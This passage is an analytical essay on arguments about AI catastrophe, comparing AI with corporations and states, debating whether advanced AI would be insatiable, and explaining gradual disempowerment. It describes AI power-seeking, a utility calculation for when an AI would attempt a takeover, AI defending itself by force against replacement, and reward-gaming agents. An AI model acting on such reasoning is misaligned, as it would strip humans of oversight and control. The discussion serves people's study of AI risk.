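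The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the same comparison to argue that people should worry more about AI. In a Financial Times article by John Thornhill, reprinted in the NZ Herald, Russell describes the fossil-fuel industry as an AI system with human components and a fixed objective of maximising profit. He says that "it has won" and that it has outwitted the rest of the human race. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues that more capable machines with fixed objectives would make a loss of human control "almost inevitable", because people can't specify what they want completely and correctly.

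According to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, Russell considers it silly to blame companies, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules." But his oil example is less clear than he makes it sound. The industry has lobbied hard, but people also buy its fuel because they want to drive and heat their homes. Some of the damage comes from giving people what they want now at the expense of what they will want later, which doesn't require a machine that can outwit them.

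Writers have drawn at least three conclusions from comparing companies with AI. Chiang concludes that the power of large technology companies is the real problem and superintelligent AI a distraction. Russell concludes that companies are an early warning about AI. Grace concludes that the argument for AI catastrophe leaves something out. Chiang and Russell stress how much harm companies do, but Grace's argument depends on companies having been survivable, so it becomes weaker the worse their record turns out to be.

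### Purdue Pharma

Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, shows how a company can carry on after a severe penalty. In 2007 an affiliated company, Purdue Frederick, pleaded guilty in US federal court to misbranding the drug, which its staff had marketed as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. The company and three executives, who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, agreed to pay more than $600 million.

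In November 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three more federal felonies, for conduct between 2007 and 2017. According to the US Department of Justice, the company admitted telling the Drug Enforcement Administration that it ran an effective programme to stop its drugs being diverted to illegal use. Meanwhile, it kept marketing opioids to more than 100 healthcare providers it had good reason to suspect of diverting them. It also admitted conspiring to pay illegal kickbacks, including payments to encourage doctors to prescribe more of its drugs.

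If Purdue had a notion of "enough", neither its profits nor its first conviction brought it to that point. The first penalty made some ways of selling opioids more expensive, but it seems to have done little to change the company's goals. The case supports the claim that some institutions stop only when they are forced to.

The Purdue case also supports Grace, because prosecutors, states and thousands of other claimants pursued the company, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2019. This came too late for the people who had died, but Purdue never came close to escaping the power of the courts. One notorious prosecution can't establish how companies usually behave, and measurements of many firms are better evidence of that.

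### Why states are a better test

Companies operate under more powerful institutions. The US government would not let an oil company keep nuclear weapons, and could seize the company's assets if the company tried. That no company has taken over the world may therefore be better evidence of governments' power than of what companies would do if left alone. Nobody could restrain an AI system able to overpower humanity. The most powerful states are closer to that position than companies are, since no court or police force can reliably compel them.

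The nuclear arms race is probably the most extreme thing that states have done in pursuit of security. The US government has declassified the size of its own stockpile, which does not include retired warheads waiting to be taken apart:

| Year | Warheads in the US stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1960 | 18,638 |
| 1967 | 31,255 |
| 1989 | 22,217 |
| 2023 | 3,748 |

The US nuclear stockpile grew more than a hundredfold between 1950 and 1967, then fell by 88% from its peak. Most other nuclear states publish much less about their arsenals, but the Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2025, including retired ones.

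During the Cold War build-up, it would have been hard to name a number of warheads that would satisfy either superpower. Each wanted enough to survive an attack by the other and hit back, so each new weapon on one side gave the other a reason to build more. Such a goal has no fixed stopping point, even if neither side wants weapons for their own sake.

The later figures don't fit the picture of an insatiable state very well. The US stockpile shrank by more than 9,000 warheads between 1967 and 1989, while the Soviet arsenal kept growing and overtook it. American planners evidently did not think that more warheads were always better. The cuts after 1989 were deeper, once the rivalry had eased and the two sides had agreed treaties to limit their weapons. But the number of warheads is a poor measure of power. Newer weapons were more accurate and a few hundred could still destroy a country, so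 a state could retire weapons it no longer needed without giving up much.

The nuclear case also weakens the corporations objection. Grace can say that people don't generally consider companies a threat to human existence, but many people do consider states with nuclear weapons one. Rewriting her three premises for states gives a conclusion that isn't obviously false, so it is weaker evidence that the argument contains a mistake. States have so far avoided nuclear war with one another, but 80 years is a short record from which to infer that they always will.

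### Conflict between states and conflict with AI

The philosopher Rory Svarc defends a more hopeful view of AI by comparing it to states. In their reply to his paper and several others in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne report his argument that an AI whose goals conflict with ours need not destroy us, since states often have conflicting goals and do not inevitably destroy one another. They also report his point that an agent can seek power without seeking enough to wipe out everyone else, just as a state may want power and still place at least a modest value on the welfare of people in other countries.

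Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to the general point but make two replies. The first is that states keep the peace partly because each worries about the damage others could do to it. This kind of deterrence requires somewhat comparable power, and it isn't clear that people could deter a vastly more powerful AI.

The second is that they are considering the risk from AI over thousands of years, and in that time states could well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 92% chance of surviving for 80 years, but only a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand. The record since 1945 is therefore weak evidence that states are safe in the long run.

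The reply about deterrence is strong, but it doesn't explain everything. Nuclear powers mostly leave small neighbours in existence even when those neighbours can't deter them. They may expect to lose trade and allies from an attack, or their leaders and citizens may care somewhat about the people who would die. An AI might not have these reasons. But powerful states have often conquered and dispossessed weaker peoples, so relying on their restraint would be unwise.

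Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that an AI's circumstances would affect how dangerous its desire for power was. If people kept destroying AI systems, replacing them and frustrating their goals, those systems would have more reason to protect themselves by force. Even an AI with modest wants could have this reason, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue.

### Breadth, quality and speed of thought

Many people who worry about AI reply to the corporations objection by saying that companies are not intelligent in the relevant way. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, explains this with a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* between systems that think much faster than people, systems that combine many minds, and systems that think better. Companies come closest to the kind that combines many minds. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places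 at once because people can divide such work among themselves. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

A simple model shows why extra people add so little to the quality of the best idea. Suppose each employee proposes one plan, and the plans' scores are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds fall between 85 and 115. On average, the best of ten plans will score about 123, the best of a hundred about 138, and the best of a thousand about 149, only 11 points more than the best of a hundred.

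Even this overstates what the company can do, because colleagues with similar training tend to have similar ideas, and somebody in charge has to recognise the best plan. *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong forum post that describes companies as AIs built out of people ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), concedes that they are good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up.

Hiring more staff also does little to speed up decisions. If ten managers must approve a decision in turn and each needs a day to consider it, a thousand more employees won't reduce the ten days it takes. The delay gives governments and rivals time to respond. Software might do a large amount of work and also react in seconds.

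A commenter on the AISafety.info article disagrees and sees no reason why a clever enough organisation of ordinary minds couldn't produce better or even faster thinking. A company's structure might matter as much as the intelligence of its staff. That is possible in principle, but the commenter gives no example of a company that has done it.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* uses a stricter test. Roughly, an agent is instrumentally efficient if nobody can find a better way to achieve its goals than the one it chooses. For example, nobody watching a top chess program can expect to suggest a better move. Companies don't meet this standard, because outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following. If companies did meet it, a customer could get the best nuclear power station anyone could imagine just by writing a contract that paid for it, and nobody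 expects that to work.

These replies identify real differences between companies and the AI systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. They also add the kind of detail Grace asks for, by specifying which abilities would make AI more dangerous. But they don't show that these abilities would be enough. Grace doubts that intelligence overwhelms every other advantage. By the estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness also matter, and an AI might start with little of each. The comparison between people may be a poor guide to a mind far outside the human range, but it puts the burden of proof on those who say that intelligence alone would decide the contest.

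None of these replies addresses whether AI or a company would ever have enough. If Purdue's managers had been able to think a thousand times faster, the company would have had the same goal and been much better at achieving it. Someone who distinguishes AI from companies by quality or speed of thought has conceded that the new danger lies in what AI could do, and has given no reason to think that it would want more than companies do.

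### Whether companies pursue anything consistently

The reply that companies are incoherent bears more directly on the question of "enough". A company is a group of people with different aims. A manager may pass up a profitable deal because it could land them in prison, or because they would rather go home. If someone at the company murdered a rival firm's chief executive, they would bear the risk, while most of the benefit would go to shareholders.

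A company may stop seeking more profit even if it always counts more profit as better. It stops because the person who would have to take the next step has had enough, or has little to gain from taking it. An AI system that acted as a single agent would lack this source of restraint.

A company with several aims can still be insatiable. Stross says that companies differ from the naive picture of a paperclip maximiser because they have multiple agendas. Besides its official purpose, a company pursues profit, expansion and whatever its leaders want. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a single insatiable want makes the whole set insatiable, and this would apply to a company as much as to an AI. The restraint comes from people within the company, whose conflicting aims sometimes lead them to refuse or fail to act for it.

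It is also far from certain that AI systems would be more coherent. Grace points out that always taking the best action requires more computation than any physical system could do, so every real agent only approximates a maximiser. She calls these approximations "pseudo-agents" and imagines a range of them, from a thermostat, to a system that also opens and closes the windows, to one that keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire.

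An AI system might be useful without pursuing a goal to the extreme. Grace describes a system that reliably keeps a house tidy by following a vast number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It wouldn't search for strange new ways to tidy, and nothing would push it to become more consistent. She thinks businesses may prefer systems like this, for much the same reason that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

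An agent that tries to fix its inconsistencies also doesn't always succeed. In another of Grace's examples, an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it doesn't always rank oranges above pears, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, and is as inconsistent as before. She suspects that such failures are rarer than improvements but doesn't know.

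The incoherence of companies therefore helps explain their restraint, but it can distinguish them from AI only if AI systems turn out to be much more coherent, and that claim would need its own evidence.

### People who can refuse

Companies and states also depend on people who will refuse to do some things. Tobacco companies sold cigarettes for decades after their scientists knew the dangers, but their directors and workers would presumably have objected to a plan that would kill everyone, including themselves and their families. An institution that needs staff to carry out its plans can't easily pursue a goal that all of them would hate, whereas a paperclip maximiser that ran its own factories would have no staff to object.

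The Purdue case shows how limited this protection can be. The company needed sales representatives, managers and doctors to carry out its plans, and enough of them did. People are much more likely to refuse when they or people they love would be harmed, or when they can see exactly what their work will do. So refusal can prevent the worst outcomes and still allow a great deal of harm to strangers.

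Nuclear weapons make this protection more fragile, because only a few people may have the chance to refuse. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this a false alarm and reported it as one. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had passed the warning on as genuine, but the outcome depended partly on his judgement.

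People's power to refuse orders can restrain an institution, whatever its goals and however clever it is. A government can want total victory and employ brilliant strategists, but its soldiers may still refuse to fire on a crowd. This power to refuse may be the best candidate for the difference that Grace wants written into the argument, because it explains why institutions with very large ambitions have usually stopped short of the worst they could do. It would also explain why companies and states might become more dangerous if AI replaced the people who can now refuse.

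## The case that advanced AI need not be insatiable

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the premise that an advanced AI system would always want more. Some critics reject this premise because being very good at getting things doesn't imply wanting them endlessly. An AI system that needed no staff would have nobody to refuse its orders, but that matters much less if the system has no use for a continent full of factories.

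An advanced AI system could have limited wants, since a planner of any ability could have the utility function from the paperclip example that stops rising at ten paperclips. It is harder to tell whether the systems people actually build would have limited wants and keep them as they became more capable.

### Whether intelligence brings judgement

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. It is usually cited as a reason for worry, since it implies that a brilliant system could care only about having more paperclips. It equally implies that a brilliant system could want to win tonight's chess game and nothing afterwards. The thesis therefore does not support the claim that advanced AI would be insatiable, only the claim that intelligence would not make an AI moderate.

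In *The Midas Machine* (2026), Katalin Balog argues that insatiability is not a general feature of goal-seeking creatures or of current AI. Animal behavior partly supports her, since a full lion will usually let a zebra walk past. However, lions evolved limited appetites because constant hunting wastes energy and risks injury, and an AI system's training might include no similar pressure to stop. On current AI, AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* agrees that models trained to imitate human text don't behave as the classic arguments predict.

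Balog also argues that reason includes judging which ends are worth having. If she is right, a system that turned a continent into paperclips would be reasoning badly, even if it did so efficiently. Bostrom can accept this without giving up his thesis because, as Bales and colleagues explain, he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding the best means to an end. He and Balog could agree about everything the system would do and disagree only about whether to call it rational.

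According to Bales and colleagues, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that an AI system could be skilled at finding means to any goal, but argue that it would threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on its goals and change them. Such a system, they argue, would seek rational and ethical coherence, and so might drop an arbitrary goal it started with. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way, so it is unclear why an AI system would need to.

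That reply seems right to the extent that a dangerous plan requires only skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. Reflection may also lead to goals that have no end point. Someone who thinks hard about ethics may conclude that saving the millionth life matters as much as saving the first. Good judgement about goals would probably rule out maximising paperclips, but it might not rule out always wanting more of something better.

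### Pursuing a goal without taking every chance

Grace's case for limited AI doesn't require the AI to be wise about which goals are worth pursuing. Her pseudo-agents push towards a goal in many situations but don't judge everything by it, so they can pass up an effective way of advancing it.

Grace thinks the usual argument for catastrophe may use "goal-directed" in two senses. Businesses want systems that can take an objective and work out how to achieve it, but the argument only works if those systems also have an interest in controlling anything that might help. She imagines an AI system that tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It makes strategic plans and forecasts the market, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains, because its designers built it to behave like someone running a shop.

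Buyers may even pay to avoid maximisers. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal would wreck the world, a less extreme system with the same fault would cause smaller problems first, such as buying up all the printer paper in a city to make sure one office never ran out. Grace expects businesses to prefer systems that achieve most of what they want without side effects that outweigh the benefit. She adds that these systems would probably still be more goal-directed than is good for society, since some of the harm would fall on other people.

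Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that Grace's objections have answers elsewhere or do not apply to a slightly different version of the argument. They agree that an AI system could drive a car across town without any dangerous inventiveness. But they argue that people will also want AI to do things nobody has managed, such as preventing all diseases, and a system that reliably did so would have to find methods nobody had thought of. Competition would also make tasks harder. If one party's AI can win elections by placing advertisements, the other party will want an AI that can beat it. Jenner and Treutlein expect most of the new methods to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

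This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will remain collections of simple reflexes. It is much weaker evidence that they will be insatiable, because a system could search a vast number of possible cures for a disease and still stop once the disease was gone. Jenner and Treutlein's argument doesn't require an insatiable system, since a single strange and destructive plan could do the harm. In that case, the danger comes from giving AI very hard tasks, whether or not it has a notion of "enough".

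### Short deadlines and poor means

Gathering resources takes time, so it helps only an agent that will still care about its goal once it has them. In Grace's example, someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend that time building up resources to invest in better chess. She points out that people often have goals for several years ahead but rarely for a hundred years ahead, so businesses may have little reason to train AI systems to have very distant goals. She acknowledges that training for short-term goals might produce long-term ones anyway.

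Bostrom's argument about impatience doesn't apply here, because the chess player places no value on anything after the game. Bostrom's impatient agent still cares slightly about the next century, so it may be worth launching a space probe that triples its resources.

However, a deadline limits which resources are useful to an agent without limiting how many it could use. A trading program that values only this afternoon's profit has no reason to build a data centre, but it might have a strong reason to borrow a billion dollars. Jenner and Treutlein argue that if an AI could take over the world within a year, a goal a few years away would be enough to make it dangerous. The faster an AI system could gain power, the less protection a short deadline would give.

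Grace also argues that taking over the world is a poor way to achieve most goals, such as finding romance. It is a worse option when the agent has less left to gain. Suppose an AI system can achieve 90% of the highest possible utility by ordinary work. A takeover would give it 100% if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so it is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 90%. If utility has no ceiling and a successful takeover would bring a thousand times as much as ordinary work, it is worth trying at any chance above 0.1%.

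Grace imagines AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share, within broad legality, and never find that murdering everyone is the best strategy. Market share can't exceed 100%, so the example favours her argument. A system that tried to maximise Amazon's revenue might have far more to gain from seizing power.

### Goals in ordinary language

People worry about AI goals partly because goals are hard to express as a reward. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe researchers who wanted an agent to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent based on the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the brick over, which raised the underside without stacking anything.

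In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a place with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a place with many keys and few chests, it turned out to have learned to pursue keys as a goal alongside opening chests. The number of chests limited how many keys were useful, but training had rewarded the agent for collecting keys as well as for opening chests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise the disturbing possibility that an agent could come to want power for its own sake in the same way.

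Their proposed remedy is the language agent. It is built around a large language model such as GPT-4, a system trained on vast amounts of text. A program around the model stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, and adds descriptions of what the agent observes to its memory. The model uses the goals and the most relevant memories to write a plan, which the agent carries out and revises as events unfold. In a simulated town of such agents, one called Sam Moore woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading his neighbours to vote for him.

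If someone tells a language agent to open chests and explains that keys are useful for this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect it to collect only as many keys as it needs. The underlying model already encodes the fact that spare keys are useless. Many everyday requests have a similar limit that nobody needs to state. For example, someone who asks an assistant to organise a Valentine's Day party wants it to book only as much space as the party needs.

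Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the possible benefit with an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He put the chance that people would catastrophically lose control of AI at about 10%, assuming they develop artificial general intelligence, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini understand as an agent able to pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. The estimate multiplies four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

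| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems unlikely to seek power are much harder to build than similar ones that may seek it | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
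| Overall | About 10% | About 0.05% | About 1.9% |

The size of each reduction is assumed for illustration, not measured. Two of the large reductions, both tenfold, together account for most of the difference. The estimate also leaves out people who deliberately use an obedient agent to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini makes that limit clear in a later reply to Yum, who worries that making AI easier to align would make it easier to misuse.

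Ordinary language doesn't supply a limit when the speaker wants none. "Make as much money as you can" is a clear instruction, and an agent that understood it perfectly would have no reason to stop at a million dollars. Ordinary language helps most when people want something limited but have trouble expressing it as a number.

The argument also assumes that the goal in the agent's files determines what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered that a more advanced model might develop its own goals and write plans that secretly served them. They thought this less pressing than it seemed, partly because nobody tells the model that its words control an agent. They also noted that developers would have reason to invest in reinforcement learning if language agents performed worse. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models to act as agents. A model trained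 this way could learn that its words control an agent, and might come to pursue whatever its training had rewarded, as the key collector did.

### Whether an inconsistent agent would turn into a maximiser

The main reply to Grace is that a pseudo-agent would become a maximiser. Omohundro argues that inconsistent preferences leave an agent open to exploitation, which gives it reason to remove them.

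AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. Suppose the agent has an apple and will pay one cent to swap its fruit for one it prefers. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple, so it ends up with an apple again and three cents less. Anyone who keeps offering these swaps can take the rest of its money, so philosophers call such an agent a money pump.

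Coherence arguments, including Omohundro's, generalise from cases like this. They rely on several rules of consistency, and Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* finds a compelling argument of this kind for three of the four it discusses. For the fourth, continuity, it finds only something close to one. Continuity, the rule with the weakest support, is also the one that would forbid an absolute restraint such as always putting the avoidance of human deaths first and considering paperclips only to break ties. An agent with that restraint would violate continuity because no number of paperclips could make up for even the smallest added risk of a death.

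Bales and colleagues also cite Thornley and Bales, who have each argued that avoiding exploitation is less directly connected to maximising expected utility than simple versions of the argument assume.

Even if the theorems are right, they don't change an agent by themselves. According to AI Impacts, the agent would have to notice its inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss to make fixing it a priority, see the loss as a reason to change its preferences, and be able to change them. The fruit trader might instead conclude that its three cents were well spent, since it preferred the result of every swap.

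Grace (2021) nevertheless thinks the pressure towards goal-directed behaviour is real. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* responds to an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground maximises a function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Knowing that an AI maximises expected utility would then not help predict what it will do.

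Grace replies that what happens inside the agent also matters. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying each other's company, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but the second couple will probably drive off once they agree. Similarly, an agent with conflicting preferences has a reason to change, even if an observer could invent a goal that fits everything it has done so far.

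She also expects such changes to make agents pursue their goals more forcefully on average, because conflicting aims waste effort. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities will keep undoing its own work. But she doesn't know how strong the pressure to become consistent is. People are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that well-designed computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution far longer.

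The direction of change is uncertain too. Repairing one inconsistency need not produce a sensible maximiser, as Grace's example of the agent that revalued its oranges showed. Suppose the fruit trader decides to value apples and pears equally. It will now swap a pear for an apple only if the swap is free, but it still prefers pears to quinces and quinces to apples, so each round costs it two cents. If it then values pears and quinces equally, each round costs one cent. If it also values quinces and apples equally, nobody can exploit it, but it no longer has any preference among the three fruits.

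The trader could instead have reversed its preference for quinces over apples and ended up with an ordinary ranking of apples, then pears, then quinces. The money-pump argument shows that the original preferences are flawed, but doesn't determine which repair to make. In practice, the result would depend on how the agent detected problems and what it could change. Grace's answer therefore makes it less certain that such an agent would become a consistent maximiser, but doesn't rule it out.

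Making the trader's preferences consistent wouldn't make it insatiable, because an agent can consistently rank apples above pears and want only one apple. The paperclip maker whose utility stops rising at ten paperclips is also consistent. Pressure towards consistency might turn a satisficer into a maximiser that keeps checking its ten paperclips, but it gives the agent no reason to want an eleventh for its own sake. The pressure may also be weaker on an agent with limited wants. A fruit trader with far more money than it could use could pay three cents a round and lose nothing it valued until its money began to run short.

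## The case that the danger lies in institutions that no longer need people

Grace's corporations objection treats companies and AI systems as separate agents. But companies and states will probably use much of the most advanced AI themselves, and may give it the jobs of people who can now refuse an order. The safety record of companies with human staff would then be poor evidence about companies without them. Even without an insatiable AI, a company that sought no more profit than it does today could become more dangerous because fewer people could stop it.

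### A battery company without people

Scott Alexander described how this might happen in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a speculative piece loosely inspired by the philosopher Nick Land. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but all these people want something else from it.

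Alexander then removes the people one at a time. An algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a program replaces the chief executive. Each change makes the company more profitable. Next, an investment fund run by software buys the company, which switches from making batteries for family cars to making them for trucks that carry raw materials. If this happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies, which would sell to one another. The economy could keep opening mines and building factories without serving anyone.

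The simplest version has only two companies, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses those robots to produce steel. They could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and robots, whether or not anybody wanted either.

Alexander doubts that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to those companies, so all of them ultimately depend on human demand. People also put up the original money, so he thinks they would remain the final shareholders, though he isn't sure. But he mentions an accident in which two bidding programs reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics cost more than $20 million.

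He also worries that small distortions could add up. Suppose a hundred companies stand between a mine and the final customer, and each matches the wishes of the next with 98% accuracy. If the errors compounded, the mine would match the customer's wishes with about 13% accuracy. Customers who stopped buying would correct many of these errors, so a real supply chain should do better.

Alexander doesn't expect the future to look like this, because he thinks superintelligence will probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone can build an economy around it. His story is still useful because every step is an ordinary business decision, and no AI system has to seek power for itself.

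### How being needed gives people a veto

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed ideas like Alexander's into a general argument. Gradual disempowerment means people lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in one role after another, with no sudden seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

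Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies what people want, whether the system is an economy, a government or an AI. People keep economies and governments aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. But these institutions also serve people because the institutions need them. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, even if its leaders care nothing for children. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second source of alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

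The argument has four steps:

1. Institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and buyers.
2. People can withhold what an institution needs, which gives them a veto over some of what it does.
3. AI can replace people in these roles, and each replacement removes a veto.
4. Institutions that keep relying on people lose out to competitors that don't.

The veto usually belongs to a group. An airline can replace one pilot who resigns, but it can't fly if they all do. When only a few people can carry out an order, one refusal may be enough to block it. If an illegal plan needs twenty people and each has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty comply is about 12%. If the plan needs two people, the chance is 81%, and if it needs none, nobody can stop it by refusing.

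Real institutions get their way more often than this, because they can promote obedient staff and hide the purpose of an order. But staff who comply may still reveal what they were asked to do. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, counts whistleblowers among the "implicit guardrails" that disappear when an institution automates its work.

### The steps in one company

Suppose Alexander's battery company could save money by secretly dumping toxic waste in a river. While people run it, engineers have to plan the dumping, truckers have to carry the waste, and accountants have to hide the payments. Any of them could refuse or call a journalist. If the story came out, the workers might strike and car buyers might choose another brand.

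Once a company that dumps waste has robots running its factory and driving its trucks, it has no workers there who could strike. If software also does the engineering and the accounts, hardly anyone knows about the dumping. A boycott by ordinary motorists won't cost the company much if it sells mainly to other automated companies. Government inspectors could still stop the dumping, but they would have to discover it without help from inside.

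Competition could make it hard for owners to keep their staff, even if they see this coming and want to. Suppose a battery sells for $100 and costs $95 to make with people or $80 without them. An automated rival can cut its price to $90 and still make $10 on each battery, while a company that kept its staff would lose $5 on each one if it matched that price. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure over decisions, since a company that waits for people to check every investment or choice of supplier may lose to one that lets AI decide.

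This pressure works only if people cost more than they contribute. A company whose engineers catch a fault before it sets fire to customers' cars may beat a cheaper rival. Governments could also require every battery maker to keep people in certain roles, so that no domestic rival gains by removing them. Kulveit and colleagues favour such rules but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. Companies have more reason to get around a rule when it costs them more, and countries that refuse to adopt it may grow richer than those that do.

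### The steps in one state

A state depends on its citizens for money. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 of them from people's wages and spending. A general strike would threaten most of its income. Years later it collects 400 units, but AI companies pay 360 of them and people only 40. A strike by every citizen would now threaten a tenth of its income, so the government has much less reason to worry about what its citizens think.

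A state also needs people to use force on its behalf. It can't treat the public too badly, because soldiers and police come from the public and might refuse orders or let somebody overthrow the government. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken this restraint. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced enough AI might predict protests and shut them down before they had any effect. Fisher notes that a commander who wanted to seize power would no longer have to persuade an army to help.

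Finally, people write, interpret and enforce the law, so officials and judges can use discretion when a rule would be cruel. If AI took over much of this work, the law might become too complicated for citizens to understand without AI. Elections could still take place, but the public's choice between politicians would matter less if politicians depended on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law says.

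The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and rely less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that a government can become less responsive to its people when it needs them less. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. The example of these two countries suggests that people can lose political influence, or never gain it, and still live comfortably.

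Norway is a harder case for the argument because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions may therefore survive a fall in the state's dependence on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, so its history doesn't show what would happen if all these needs disappeared together.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution can't easily make up for the failure of another. If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for money while the state depended less on them. The companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

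Culture might change in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits how much harm it can do. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers, or perhaps without human followers at all.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer than they are now but have little say over the economy's direction. In the absolute case, they might struggle to afford food because AI companies could pay more for land and energy. Relative disempowerment doesn't have to lead to absolute disempowerment, since people with a small share of a vast economy could live very well as long as someone protected their property.

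### Whether this is ordinary institutional drift

Institutions have always tended to drift away from the people they are meant to serve, and people have often pulled them back. Kulveit and colleagues accept that governments have seized property and organised genocides without AI, but they argue that even the worst of these governments still needed people. People therefore kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet their basic needs would eventually collapse.

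*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes permanent disempowerment from ordinary drift by whether people have lost both effective influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A country that hands its tax office to AI isn't permanently disempowered if it can still take the work back. Most historical declines wouldn't qualify either, because people later reformed or overthrew the institutions responsible.

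In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people would resist long before that point. He complains that the scenario includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, so society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects political movements, conflict between groups and sudden changes of direction, partly because people respond to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has done.

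Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, including regulation and protest, but they give more attention to how it could fail. Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But a strike or a mutiny works only while an institution needs the people taking part, so resistance has to come before the institution stops needing them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, suggests that people could simply deal with the problems as they emerge, but they may not get a clear signal. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers could be doing well shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

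Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely any of this is, so both of the following numbers are personal judgements. The critique's guess is that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that people gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result.

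### Whether well-aligned AI would warn people or refuse

If AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them where things were heading. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter describes a hopeful scenario in which someone asks an AI what will happen, gets a bad prediction, and asks how to prevent it. The AI might also suggest new ways for people to coordinate.

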